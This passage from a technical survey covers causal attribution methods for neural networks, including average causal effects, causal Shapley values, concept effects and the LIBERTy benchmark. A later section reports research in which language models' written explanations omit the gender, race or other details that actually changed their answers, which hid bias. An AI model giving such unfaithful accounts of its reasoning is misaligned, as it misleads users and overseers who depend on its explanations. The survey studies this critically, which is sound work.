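The main risk is that a real cause gets a very low score or none. Suppose that a prediction depends on a variable only when ten particular others are held fixed, and that Γ holds each with probability 1/2. Only one contingency in 1,024 then holds all ten, so the variable's PCI score is below 0.001, although its responsibility is 1/11. If 1,000 samples all change this variable, there is a 38 percent chance that none of them holds all ten others fixed, and the estimate is then zero. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, finding such a cause by sampling takes as much computation as checking every possibility.

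They think giving unusual contingencies little weight is partly an advantage. Someone who starts a fire by dropping a match beside a petrol pump seems more responsible than someone whose match sets fire to a passing squirrel, which then runs to the pump. The 2015 definition counts both people as causes of the fire and doesn't distinguish between them. PCI can give the second person a lower score if Γ assigns a low probability to the squirrel's route.

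This argument works only if the analyst has built such judgements into Γ. A distribution that treats all variables alike gives even an ordinary contingency a low weight, because it is one of many. A low score could then mean that the cause acted through a very unusual event, or only that the model has many variables.

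## Scoring inputs by their average causal effect

PCI scores a variable in one case by averaging over contingencies, while the average causal effect, an older and simpler score, averages over the inputs. To compute it, one sets a single input to a chosen value, lets the others vary as usual, and measures how much the network's expected output changes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced this score for neural networks in 2019 and believed it was the first attribution method built from causal principles. They used the independent-input model from the first section, y = f(x₁, …, x_k).

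### The average causal effect and its approximation

For an input that is either 0 or 1, the average causal effect (ACE) is E[y | do(xᵢ = 1)] − E[y | do(xᵢ = 0)]. Most network inputs are continuous, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each value with a baseline:

ACE(xᵢ = a) = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] − baseline.

By default, the baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] over the whole range of the input, with every value equally likely. An analyst who knows which values matter can use another distribution or a single reference value. With the default baseline, a score of zero for one value means only that setting the input to that value gives an expected output equal to this average. The input may still influence the output.

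The obvious way to compute the expectation is to set the chosen input to a in every training example, run the network and average the outputs. This is valid when the inputs are independent, because setting one doesn't change the distribution of the others. But it takes a full pass through the data for every value of every input, so a shortcut would save time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also worry that the estimate would be very noisy with many inputs. This seems mistaken, since the error of such an average depends on the spread of the outputs and the number of examples, and not directly on the number of inputs.

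Their shortcut replaces f with a quadratic function that matches it closely near the average input (a second-order Taylor approximation):

E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here μ contains the mean of every input except xᵢ, which is fixed at a. H contains the second derivatives of f at μ. The covariances come from the training data, except that those involving xᵢ are zero because xᵢ no longer varies. The first-derivative terms are zero because deviations from a mean average to zero.

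Suppose f = x₁x₂², where x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂², which is zero at the mean input, so a score based on that gradient would make x₁ look irrelevant. But the expected output under do(x₁ = a) is a × E[x₂²] = a. The approximation gives the same value. Its first term, f(μ), is a × 0² = 0, and its only non-zero term is half the second derivative with respect to x₂, which is 2a, multiplied by the variance of 1. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 3, the baseline is 1, so setting x₁ to 3 has an ACE of 2.

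The approximation is exact here because f is quadratic in x₂. If f were x₁x₂⁴, the approximation would give 0, whereas the true answer is 3a when x₂ is normally distributed. The approximation also has trouble with networks that use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks are linear between their kinks, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere unless the output layer adds curvature. The derivation assumes smooth networks, but one of the networks in the paper's experiments uses ReLU.

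For images, H is too large to compute quickly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid computing it by running the network at μ and at points a small step ε to either side, along directions v taken from the covariances. The quantity (f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)) / ε² gives the curvature in each direction. For a network with four hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, this reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds. They also fit a polynomial to the expected outputs at evenly spaced values of a, so later queries need no further runs.

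### The first experiments

The first test used the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements. The scores showed that small petals favoured the species setosa, medium ones versicolor and large ones virginica, which agreed with a decision tree trained on the same data.

A second test used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one value at a time. The first three values of each sequence clustered around either 1 or −1, depending on the sequence's class, and the rest were noise. The network classified 98.94 percent of sequences correctly. The ACE was positive for the first two values but not for the third. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a reference input to the actual one, gave all three a positive score.

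To check which was right, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each value with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9 and the third none. They concluded that the network never considers the third value. However, this is a but-for test on inputs that carry the same information, so it has the weakness shown in the forest fire example. Replacing the third value could leave every prediction unchanged even if that value influences the network, because the first two are enough to determine the class.

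When a recurrent network's earlier inputs affect later ones, the means and covariances must come from sequences altered by the intervention. For each value of a, the program sets the input to a, runs the network over every training sequence, and estimates the means and covariances from the results. To limit computation, it considers only inputs recent enough to affect the output strongly.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied this method to a network trained on NASA flight data, for which the relevant period was about 20 seconds. In one flight, the aircraft landed on a slippery runway and the pilot could not brake in time. The network's prediction of sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown depended strongly on acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which fits the flight recorder's report. A normal flight showed no such pattern. The example is plausible, but two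 flights are too few to test the method well.

Their last experiment had a known answer. They trained a network to draw digits, with ten switches that select the digit. Turning on a digit's switch had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit appears, as it should.

### Direct and indirect effects

In non-recurrent networks, this score measures only direct effects, because the inputs are not connected to one another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* by Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) deals with inputs that affect one another in the world. In their example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education, and both affect job role. Reddy and colleagues argue that a fair model may let status affect the prediction through education and job role, but not directly.

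Suppose an input X changes from a reference value x* to x. The total effect is the resulting change in the expected output when the inputs that X influences change with it. The direct effect is the change in expected output when X moves to x but those inputs keep the values they would have under x*. The indirect effect is the change when X stays at x* but those inputs take the values they would have under x.

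Suppose a network computes f = 2X₂ from two inputs related by X₂ = 0.5X₁ + noise, where the noise has mean 0. Raising X₁ from 0 to 2 has no direct effect, because f does not depend on X₁ directly. It raises X₂ by 1 on average, which raises f by 2, so the indirect and total effects are both 2.

Reddy and colleagues say that the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true here but not in general. If f = X₁X₂ and X₂ always equals X₁, raising X₁ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1. The direct effect is 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 0. Both are 0 because each changes only one input, and the output rises only when both inputs do.

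Their method builds the links into the network. They add connections between inputs wherever a causal graph, which the analyst supplies, has an arrow. Each round of training then has two phases:

1. The program freezes the new connections and trains the rest of the network on the real inputs.
2. It takes only the inputs without causes from the data, computes the others through the new connections, and trains the whole network. A penalty grows with the squared difference between the computed inputs and the real ones.

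After training, changing one input also changes the inputs that depend on it. The method measures these effects in a network built for this purpose, so it can't explain a network already in use. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables.

Reddy and colleagues compared the total effects from their method with the true ones. Their average error was 0.06 on synthetic data, against 0.08 for the 2019 method, and 0.22 on protein data, against 0.71. On lung cancer data, their average error was 0.54 and the next best result was 0.56, but their errors had a spread of 0.33, so the difference is weak evidence that their method is better. For a fourth dataset, on the fuel economy of cars, nobody knew the true graph. They drew one, asked the language model GPT-3.5 to check each arrow, and used the result to compute the "true" effects.

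The evidence is weakest for indirect effects, which are the method's main purpose. In the only comparison that isolates them, the method had an average error of 1.67, against 1.72 for causal Shapley values, and did slightly worse than causal Shapley values on a second measure.

### Shapley values and their causal version

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a network, they divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. One starts knowing none of the feature values and adds them one at a time, noting how much each changes the expected prediction. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n features in a set N, it is

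φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S), the value function, is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction containing factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The values always add up to the difference being divided, which the ACE scores need not do.

The formula leaves open what "known" means. There are three main choices:

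- **Ordinary interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The remaining inputs come from cases that share the known values.
- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The known features are set in a causal model of the world, and the features that depend on them respond.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the third in *Causal Shapley Values*. An example with the two inputs above shows how it differs from the first. Here X₂ = 0.5X₁ + noise and f = 2X₂. Both inputs have mean 0, so the average prediction is also 0. The case to explain has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so its prediction is 6.

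| Known features | v, ordinary interventional | v, causal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | 6 | 6 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

In the ordinary version, adding x₁ never changes anything, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 6. In the causal version, setting X₁ to 2 makes X₂ equal to 1 on average, which raises the expected prediction to 2. So x₁ contributes 2 if it comes first and nothing if x₂ is already set, and its share is the average, 1. The feature x₂ contributes 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 5.

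The causal Shapley value of x₁ is thus only half of its total effect. Reddy and colleagues explain that this is because the Shapley formula also intervenes on other features, including ones through which x₁ acts. It is therefore slightly unfair that their experiments penalize causal Shapley values for differing from causal effects.

The conditional version also gives 1 and 5 in this example. But suppose the same data came from a model in which X₂ causes X₁, or in which a hidden factor causes both. Setting X₁ would then not change X₂, so the causal version would give 0 and 6. The conditional version would still give 1 and 5, because it depends only on the data and the function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the value function is often the most consequential choice in these methods and ask researchers to report which one they used.

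Another variant, the asymmetric Shapley value, considers only orders in which causes come before their effects. With the arrow from X₁ to X₂, it gives 2 and 4, so the earlier cause gets its full indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues show that this variant is unstable. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second, although the data and the network are unchanged.

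All these versions involve 2ⁿ sets of features, so most tools estimate them from a sample of those sets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated work in the causal version. If X₁ affects the outcome only through X₂, then setting X₁ as well as X₂ doesn't change the outcome, so one calculation covers both {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}. The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of sets that differ in their effect, which lies between n and 2ⁿ.

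This helps less with ordinary networks. If the network takes every feature as a direct input, no feature can block another's path to the output, and all 2ⁿ sets may differ. The method saves computation when the causal model includes background causes that are not inputs to the network.

### Should upstream causes get credit?

Janzing and colleagues defend the ordinary version, which fits their separation of a network's inputs from the features in the world. They criticise the theory behind SHAP, which calls for the conditional version. SHAP's software used the ordinary version as an approximation because it is easier to compute, but they argue that it was the right formula. They think other researchers' attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

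In their example from the first section, the function does not use the second of two inputs that are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional version gives each input a Shapley value of 1/4, while the ordinary version gives the second input 0.

They also ran experiments on linear functions, taking the correct share of an input to be its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its mean. The ordinary Shapley value came closer to this than the conditional one, both on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity. But for a linear function, the ordinary Shapley value equals this product, so the experiments show how well the software estimates it and can't show that it is the right quantity to estimate.

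Heskes and colleagues object that the ordinary version ignores root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts only through other features. They trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. They then compared a day in October with one in December, both about 13°C, which is rather cold for October but warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The ordinary version explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. The causal version also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so its explanations for the two days differed.

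Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain things, because people compare what happened with what is normal in the circumstances. They had not tested this claim on users, but recommended doing so.

The two sides disagree about which causal model the intervention acts on. Heskes and colleagues prove that their version reduces to the ordinary one if all the dependence between features comes from hidden common causes. Janzing and colleagues reach the same formula by treating the network's inputs as separate variables that do not affect one another. In the worked example, the two sides would agree about the result of every experiment. The output stays at 6 if someone types a different x₁ into the program and leaves x₂ alone, while a change to X₁ in the world tends to change X₂ and therefore the output.

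The ordinary version therefore suits an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's program uses an applicant's postcode, while the causal version suits someone who asks whether living in a poor area lowers people's scores by lowering their incomes. An input can have an ordinary Shapley value of zero and still have a large causal one. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by Bucur, one of the researchers behind the causal version, also recommends that version for explaining the processes that generate the data.

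The causal version requires more knowledge, because the analyst has to put the features, or groups of them, in causal order and say whether any remaining dependence within a group comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The order was easy to choose for the bicycles, since seasons affect the weather and not the reverse. Bucur mentions a study of social conditions and the spread of COVID-19 that had to consider three plausible orderings.

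Neither version shows how a feature relates to the real outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading. In their model, a patient with a reading of 120 has about a 99 percent probability of diabetes if they ate no carbohydrates, but below 1 percent if they ate an average amount, because breakfast then explains the high reading. A good predictor therefore lowers its estimate when carbohydrate intake is high.

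Causal Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score. Martin and Haufe call this score spurious because a large breakfast does not protect anyone from diabetes, though it correctly describes the predictor. They propose a version that measures how observing one feature changes the expected outcome while interventions set the others, which gives carbohydrates a score of zero. This version requires knowing the full causal graph and fitting two new models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features.

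### What an average hides

An input's average causal effect (ACE) can be zero even when its effect in each individual case is large. Let f = x₁x₂, where each input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Whether we set x₁ to 1 or −1, the output is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its mean is 0 and the ACE of x₁ is zero at both values. Yet flipping x₁ always reverses the output. Shapley values can reflect this effect. When both inputs are 1, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, because the calculation also considers each input after the other is known.

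Martin and Haufe use a similar product, but with inputs of 0 and 1, to show that scoring features one at a time is not enough. With these inputs, the single-feature scores are not zero, as they state, because learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard averaging over the other inputs as an advantage. Their example is the function y = ab, with a reference input of a = b = 2. Integrated Gradients gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b = 5 and about 51 when b = 100. They call this misleading because a has the same value both times. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. Averaging over b gives a = 3 the same score in both cases, so the score describes the function in general and not the effect of a in either case.

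An average causal effect can mislead an applicant to Alice's bank, which approves only men with good credit. If half of the applicants are men, giving everyone good credit would raise the approval rate to 50 percent, while giving everyone bad credit would lower it to zero. The average causal effect of good credit is therefore 0.5, but the effect is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman.

Shapley values use Alice's own data but also average over other people's. If half of the applicants have bad credit, independently of gender, the average approval rate is 25 percent. Alice's gender and her credit then each get a Shapley value of −0.125, which suggests that her credit counted against her as much as her gender did. But if we changed her credit entry to "good" and ran the model again, the bank would still reject her.

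## Measuring the effect of concepts on a prediction

People can interpret a score for each entry on a bank's form because they understand entries such as gender and credit. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a language model's are words or parts of words. A single pixel rarely means anything. In text, an applicant's gender can show up in a name, several pronouns and a mention of the women's rowing team, so changing one of those words leaves the other signs of gender in place. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, gives the example of a network that labels a photo "cow". A user wants to know whether the network responded to the animal's body or to the grassland behind it.

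Researchers measure how concepts, which are properties of an input that people can name, affect a prediction. This requires a causal model in which concepts produce the text or image, which then produces the prediction.

### Concept effects for a population and for one case

Goyal, Shalit and Kim introduced the causal concept effect (CaCE) in 2019. For a network f and a concept C that changes from c to c′, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write it as

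CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where X is the whole text or image. This is an average causal effect like the one in the previous section, but the intervention acts on something that shapes the input and not on one entry of it. For a single case x, the individual effect keeps that case's background factors ε:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x).

A classifier gives a probability for each class, so each effect is a list with one number per class.

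Comparing a network's predictions on inputs with and without a concept can give the wrong estimate of the concept's effect, because the concept may be correlated with features the network uses. Suppose half of a set of photos show cows, and there is grass in 90 percent of the cow photos and 10 percent of the others. A network recognises cows perfectly from their bodies and ignores the background. It labels 90 percent of the photos with grass "cow", and 10 percent of those without, so the estimated effect of grass is 0.8. The actual effect is zero. If we added grass to every photo, or removed it from every photo, without changing the animals, the network would label half of the photos "cow" in both cases.

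Comparing cow photos only with other cow photos would correct this mistake. The method works when someone has labelled every concept that is correlated with grass and affects the prediction, which is hard to guarantee for photographs.

### What counts as the same input with one concept changed

Measuring the individual effect requires a second version of the input in which only the concept differs. If the input is a form, an experimenter can change one number and leave everything else the same. For a text or an image, a person or program has to produce the new version, and any accidental change they make is counted as part of the concept's effect.

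"Only the concept" can also mean two things. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) hold the other concepts fixed to measure direct effects, such as the effect of changing an applicant's gender from male to female while keeping the same degree and work history. Toker and colleagues measure total effects, so the degree and work history may change along with gender.

CEBaB, an earlier benchmark from 2022, contains restaurant reviews that paid editors rewrote with one concept changed. Toker and colleagues object that these rewrites only approximate the texts that would have existed had that concept been different, because the editors did not know the process that produced the originals.

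### LIBERTy's generated texts

Toker and colleagues solve this problem by generating the originals too. They write an SCM for the concepts, draw random background factors, and have the language model GPT-4o turn the resulting concept values into a text. In their model of job applicants, two of the equations are:

- education: E = 0.4 × (R + A + G) + noise
- certificates: C = 0.15 × (E + W) + noise

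The program rounds each result and keeps it within the allowed range. R is race, coded from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian). A is one of three age groups, G is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and W is one of three levels of work experience. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Toker and colleagues took inspiration from American labour statistics but do not claim that the equations describe the real world.

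Suppose an applicant is a Black woman in the middle age group (A = 1) and the middle experience group (W = 1), with noise of 0.8 for education and 0.1 for certificates. Her education is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Her certificates value is 0.15 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.4, which rounds to 0, so she has none. Changing G to 1 while keeping the same noise raises education to 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. If work experience stays at 1, the certificates value rises to 0.55, which rounds to 1. The counterfactual applicant is then a man with a master's degree and a certificate.

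GPT-4o then writes his personal statement from the new values. It uses the same template (an outline based on a real statement) and the same persona (a few invented details about the applicant's life), because these are also background factors, which abduction keeps. GPT-4o runs without random sampling because random word choices would be a background factor that we couldn't hold fixed.

| Dataset | Text | Prediction | Pairs of texts |
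|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | personal statement | one of three quality levels | 998 |

In the disease data, the label causes the concepts because a disease produces its symptoms, but in the other two datasets the concepts cause the label.

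Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility. They found 94.2 percent of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7 percent in the CV data. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filtered out some sensitive details.

The texts also differ in ways the equations do not require. In one published pair, the only concept changed is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also says that she has led teams and increased client engagement, which the original does not mention. Under Toker and colleagues' definition, this addition is part of the effect because GPT-4o belongs to the SCM. Someone who wants to know how a screening model treats social class would consider the addition an editing error.

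### Which explanation methods came closest

Toker and colleagues know the counterfactual texts, so they can run any model on both versions and compute the exact individual effects on its predictions, as their SCM defines them. They did this for three networks trained on the generated data (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5) and two language models without that training (Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o). They then tested how well explanation methods estimate those effects without seeing the counterfactuals.

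Matching methods search a set of existing texts for similar ones that already have the new concept value, and compare predictions. Another method uses the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the text. Concept erasure removes any information about the concept that a linear function could extract from the network's internal numbers. The error in the table is an average of three distances from the true effect. The last column shows how often each method correctly ordered two concept changes by their effect on a class.

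| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, network without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

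The best method's lead over the others depends on which model is being explained. The method measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. Its error is 0.16 when explaining a trained DeBERTa and 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o.

The same method ranked 78 to 88 percent of concept pairs correctly by overall importance, depending on the dataset. ConceptShap, which gives each concept a Shapley value, ranked 33 to 45 percent correctly, worse than expected from random guessing.

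Edits by a language model were the most accurate method on CEBaB, but not on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models edit in much the same way, changing as little as possible, so the model's edits resembled CEBaB's reference answers, which people wrote. In LIBERTy, Gemini did not know the equations, so it had to guess how a change of gender would affect education.

This explanation is convincing, but it applies to LIBERTy too. The matching methods choose from texts that GPT-4o wrote under the same SCM as the reference counterfactuals, while Gemini writes in its own style and with its own assumptions. Each benchmark therefore favours methods whose edited texts come from a source like its own. The choice of prompt matters less, because matching would still have won if Toker and colleagues had used a better one. They describe their prompt as the best of four, but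 in their results another got 58 percent of orderings correct, against 54 percent for theirs.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also add up the absolute changes in a model's class probabilities to measure its sensitivity to each concept. They report that the language models without task training are less sensitive, particularly to demographic concepts, and attribute this to safety training by the developers. These are some of the figures for workplace violence, with the effect on the true label in the last row:

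| Model | Race | Gender | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| True effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

The evidence for their interpretation is weak. GPT-4o is more sensitive to race than any of the other four models, and more than the true effect justifies. Llama is about equally insensitive to everything, including the nurse's department, which no safety training would teach it to ignore. In the CV data, GPT-4o's responses to certificates (0.23) and volunteering (0.25) are also much smaller than the true effects (0.60 and 0.59). A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that neither model had seen the invented equations, so there was no reason to expect their predictions to follow them.

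These are also total effects. In the nurses' SCM, race influences the department, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department. Its score of 0.72 for race may come partly or even mostly from nurses changing departments in the counterfactual texts. Testing whether GPT-4o uses race itself would require changing the race while keeping the department the same.

### Comparing a model's stated reasons with its concept effects

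A language model can also write an explanation of its answer. Matton and colleagues test such explanations by comparing the concepts each one mentions with the concepts that change the answer. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

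They measure a concept's effect by how far the distribution of answers moves, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(answer, edited question) × ln[P(answer, edited question) / P(answer, original question)].

For the nurses, this is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. It would be zero if the answers had not changed. When a concept has several alternative values, Matton and colleagues average the effect over them. They then calculate how often the explanations cite each concept. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these citation rates, so it is high when the explanations cite the most influential concepts most often.

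GPT-4o identified the concepts in each question, wrote the edited versions and determined which concepts the explanations cited. Each edit either replaced a concept's value or removed the concept.

#### Sharing information between questions

Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each version of a question, which gives only a rough estimate of the answer distribution. They improve it with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the questions together. For each answer y and a reference answer r, the model assumes

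ln[P(y) / P(r)] = α + β × I,

where I is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. The coefficient β is the effect of the edit. Every β for concepts in the same category, such as social identity, comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates the width of the curve from all the questions. If identity edits usually change the answers a lot, the curve is wide and a large estimate stays large. If they rarely matter, the curve is narrow and the model pulls a surprising estimate towards zero. Because the curve is centred on zero, the model assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size but not in the same direction.

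The number of concepts per question is also small, often fewer than ten, so a second hierarchical model pools the faithfulness scores across questions. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. They also never mentioned the event, which had an effect of 0.03. For these three concepts alone, the correlation between effect and how often the explanations mention a concept is about −0.5. The hierarchical model gives −0.34 because GPT-4o's explanations matched the effects better on other questions.

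This estimate has a 90 percent credible interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true score has a 90 percent probability of lying in that range. The interval depends on the assumed curves as well as the data, unlike a bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the data. The credible interval does not account for mistakes in the edited questions.

#### Results on social bias and medicine

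Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to provoke social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average faithfulness, with 90 percent credible intervals, of three language models that are now several generations old.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
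| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that the oldest model gave the most faithful explanations, but the intervals overlap too much for us to be confident of this. On five bias questions with a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car, all three models scored 0.95. This helps check that the method can detect a faithful explanation.

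The individual cases are more informative than the averages. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o usually replied that it could not tell, and chose the person asking about prices only 8 percent of the time. When race and gender were removed from the question, it chose that person 95 percent of the time. Its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so they hid this effect, which probably came from safety training. They also hid that GPT-4o was biased, as it was more than twice as likely to choose the person asking about prices when that person was a Black man. Claude's explanations had the opposite fault, since 54 percent of them cited the people's identities, which had almost no effect on its answers.

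A model can score high even when the concept it cites has little effect on its answer. For a question about whether a wheelchair user or a jogger was productive, GPT-4o always cited what the two were doing and scored 0.80, but that concept had an effect of only 0.03. Their physical abilities, which it never cited, had the same effect to two decimal places. The score rescales the effects within each question, so very small differences can produce a high correlation.

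Low scores can also mislead. In one medical question, Claude had to choose a long-term treatment for a young woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude always cited her eating disorder, although removing it from the question had an effect of only 0.04. Matton and colleagues suggest that the model could still infer the disorder from her refusal of meals and her belief that she was overweight. This is the forest fire problem again, since removing one of several sufficient clues changes nothing. Claude may have had good reason to cite the disorder, but the test counts this against it. For future work, Matton and colleagues propose changing correlated concepts together.

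The same question provides stronger evidence of an unfaithful explanation. Removing the statement that the patient was "alert and oriented" had the largest effect of any concept, changing Claude's preferred treatment from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient care, but Claude's explanation never mentioned this concept.

Matton and colleagues hand-checked 50 edited questions from each set and found errors in 6 percent of the bias questions and 10 percent of the medical ones. Some edits changed a concept in one place but not another, and others changed a second concept by mistake. In the question about drugs, GPT-4o changed both race and gender when asked to change only race, so the researchers relabelled the concept "social identities". They checked every edit used in the individual cases they published, but not every edit used to calculate the averages.

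### Explaining images through a causal model of concepts

Matton and colleagues assume that an editor can change each concept separately. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, instead model how the concepts affect one another, and use that model to explain an existing classifier. Their framework has three parts: an SCM of the concepts z, a generator α that turns concepts into an image, and the classifier h. Since no list of concepts describes a whole photo, the generator has a second input, w, for everything else, such as the background:

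x = α(z, w), prediction = h(x).

An explanation gives the probability p that the prediction would have been different if certain concepts had been different. To find p, a program changes those concepts in the SCM, calculates the probability of each resulting combination of the other concepts, generates an image for each combination and runs the classifier on it. For example, if making a young person old turns their hair grey with probability 0.3, and the prediction changes exactly when the hair is grey, then p = 0.3.

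Bjøru and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labels celebrities' faces as young or not. Adding glasses to portraits of a man and a woman did not change either label. Adding grey hair made the classifier label the man old, but not the woman.

Such an explanation can attribute the prediction only to concepts on the chosen list, because everything else stays in w, which is fixed. Bjøru and colleagues chose the concepts most strongly correlated with the photo's true label. An auditor would want to know if the classifier relied on something else by mistake, but the list might leave that out.

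The framework also needs the concepts' causal order. Bjøru and colleagues used a structure-learning program in which a language model set the direction of the arrows, and they required age and gender to be independent. Even a correct set of arrows does not determine the equations, and Bjøru and colleagues point out that no amount of data would. When the equations are uncertain, their method can return an interval for p. If we knew only that the hair would turn grey with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, p would have the same range. With arrows and probabilities but no equations, the method can answer only interventional questions.

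The generator, StarGAN, is another source of error. It is a network that edits a photo to match a list of concepts, and in this experiment the original photo serves as w. The theory requires w to be independent of the concepts, but the original photo shows them all. If StarGAN leaves traces of the old hair colour or adds wrinkles when it turns hair grey, the classifier may respond to those.

### Training a network to rely on its concepts

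An alternative is to build a network that has to use named concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents CCW-Net, which takes the internal activations of an existing network and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each concept. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how. A final stage computes the output from these vectors alone. Experimenters can change the vectors directly, so they don't need an image or text editor.

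Training penalises the network for failing to meet three conditions:

- Necessity: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that represents it as present should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the effect of switching on all the vectors should equal the sum of the effects of switching on each one alone.

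A fourth, optional penalty prevents one present concept from doing all the work.

The necessity condition is odd because training discourages the concept "climb" from changing a flight controller's output when it is switched on while the aircraft is not climbing. If the controller relies on that concept, one would expect switching it on to change the controls. Independence is also restrictive. Alice's bank approves only men with good credit, so switching on either concept alone does nothing, but switching on both gets the loan. Training would penalise a network for following this rule exactly. Adding up contributions suits steering commands better than it suits rules that contain "and".

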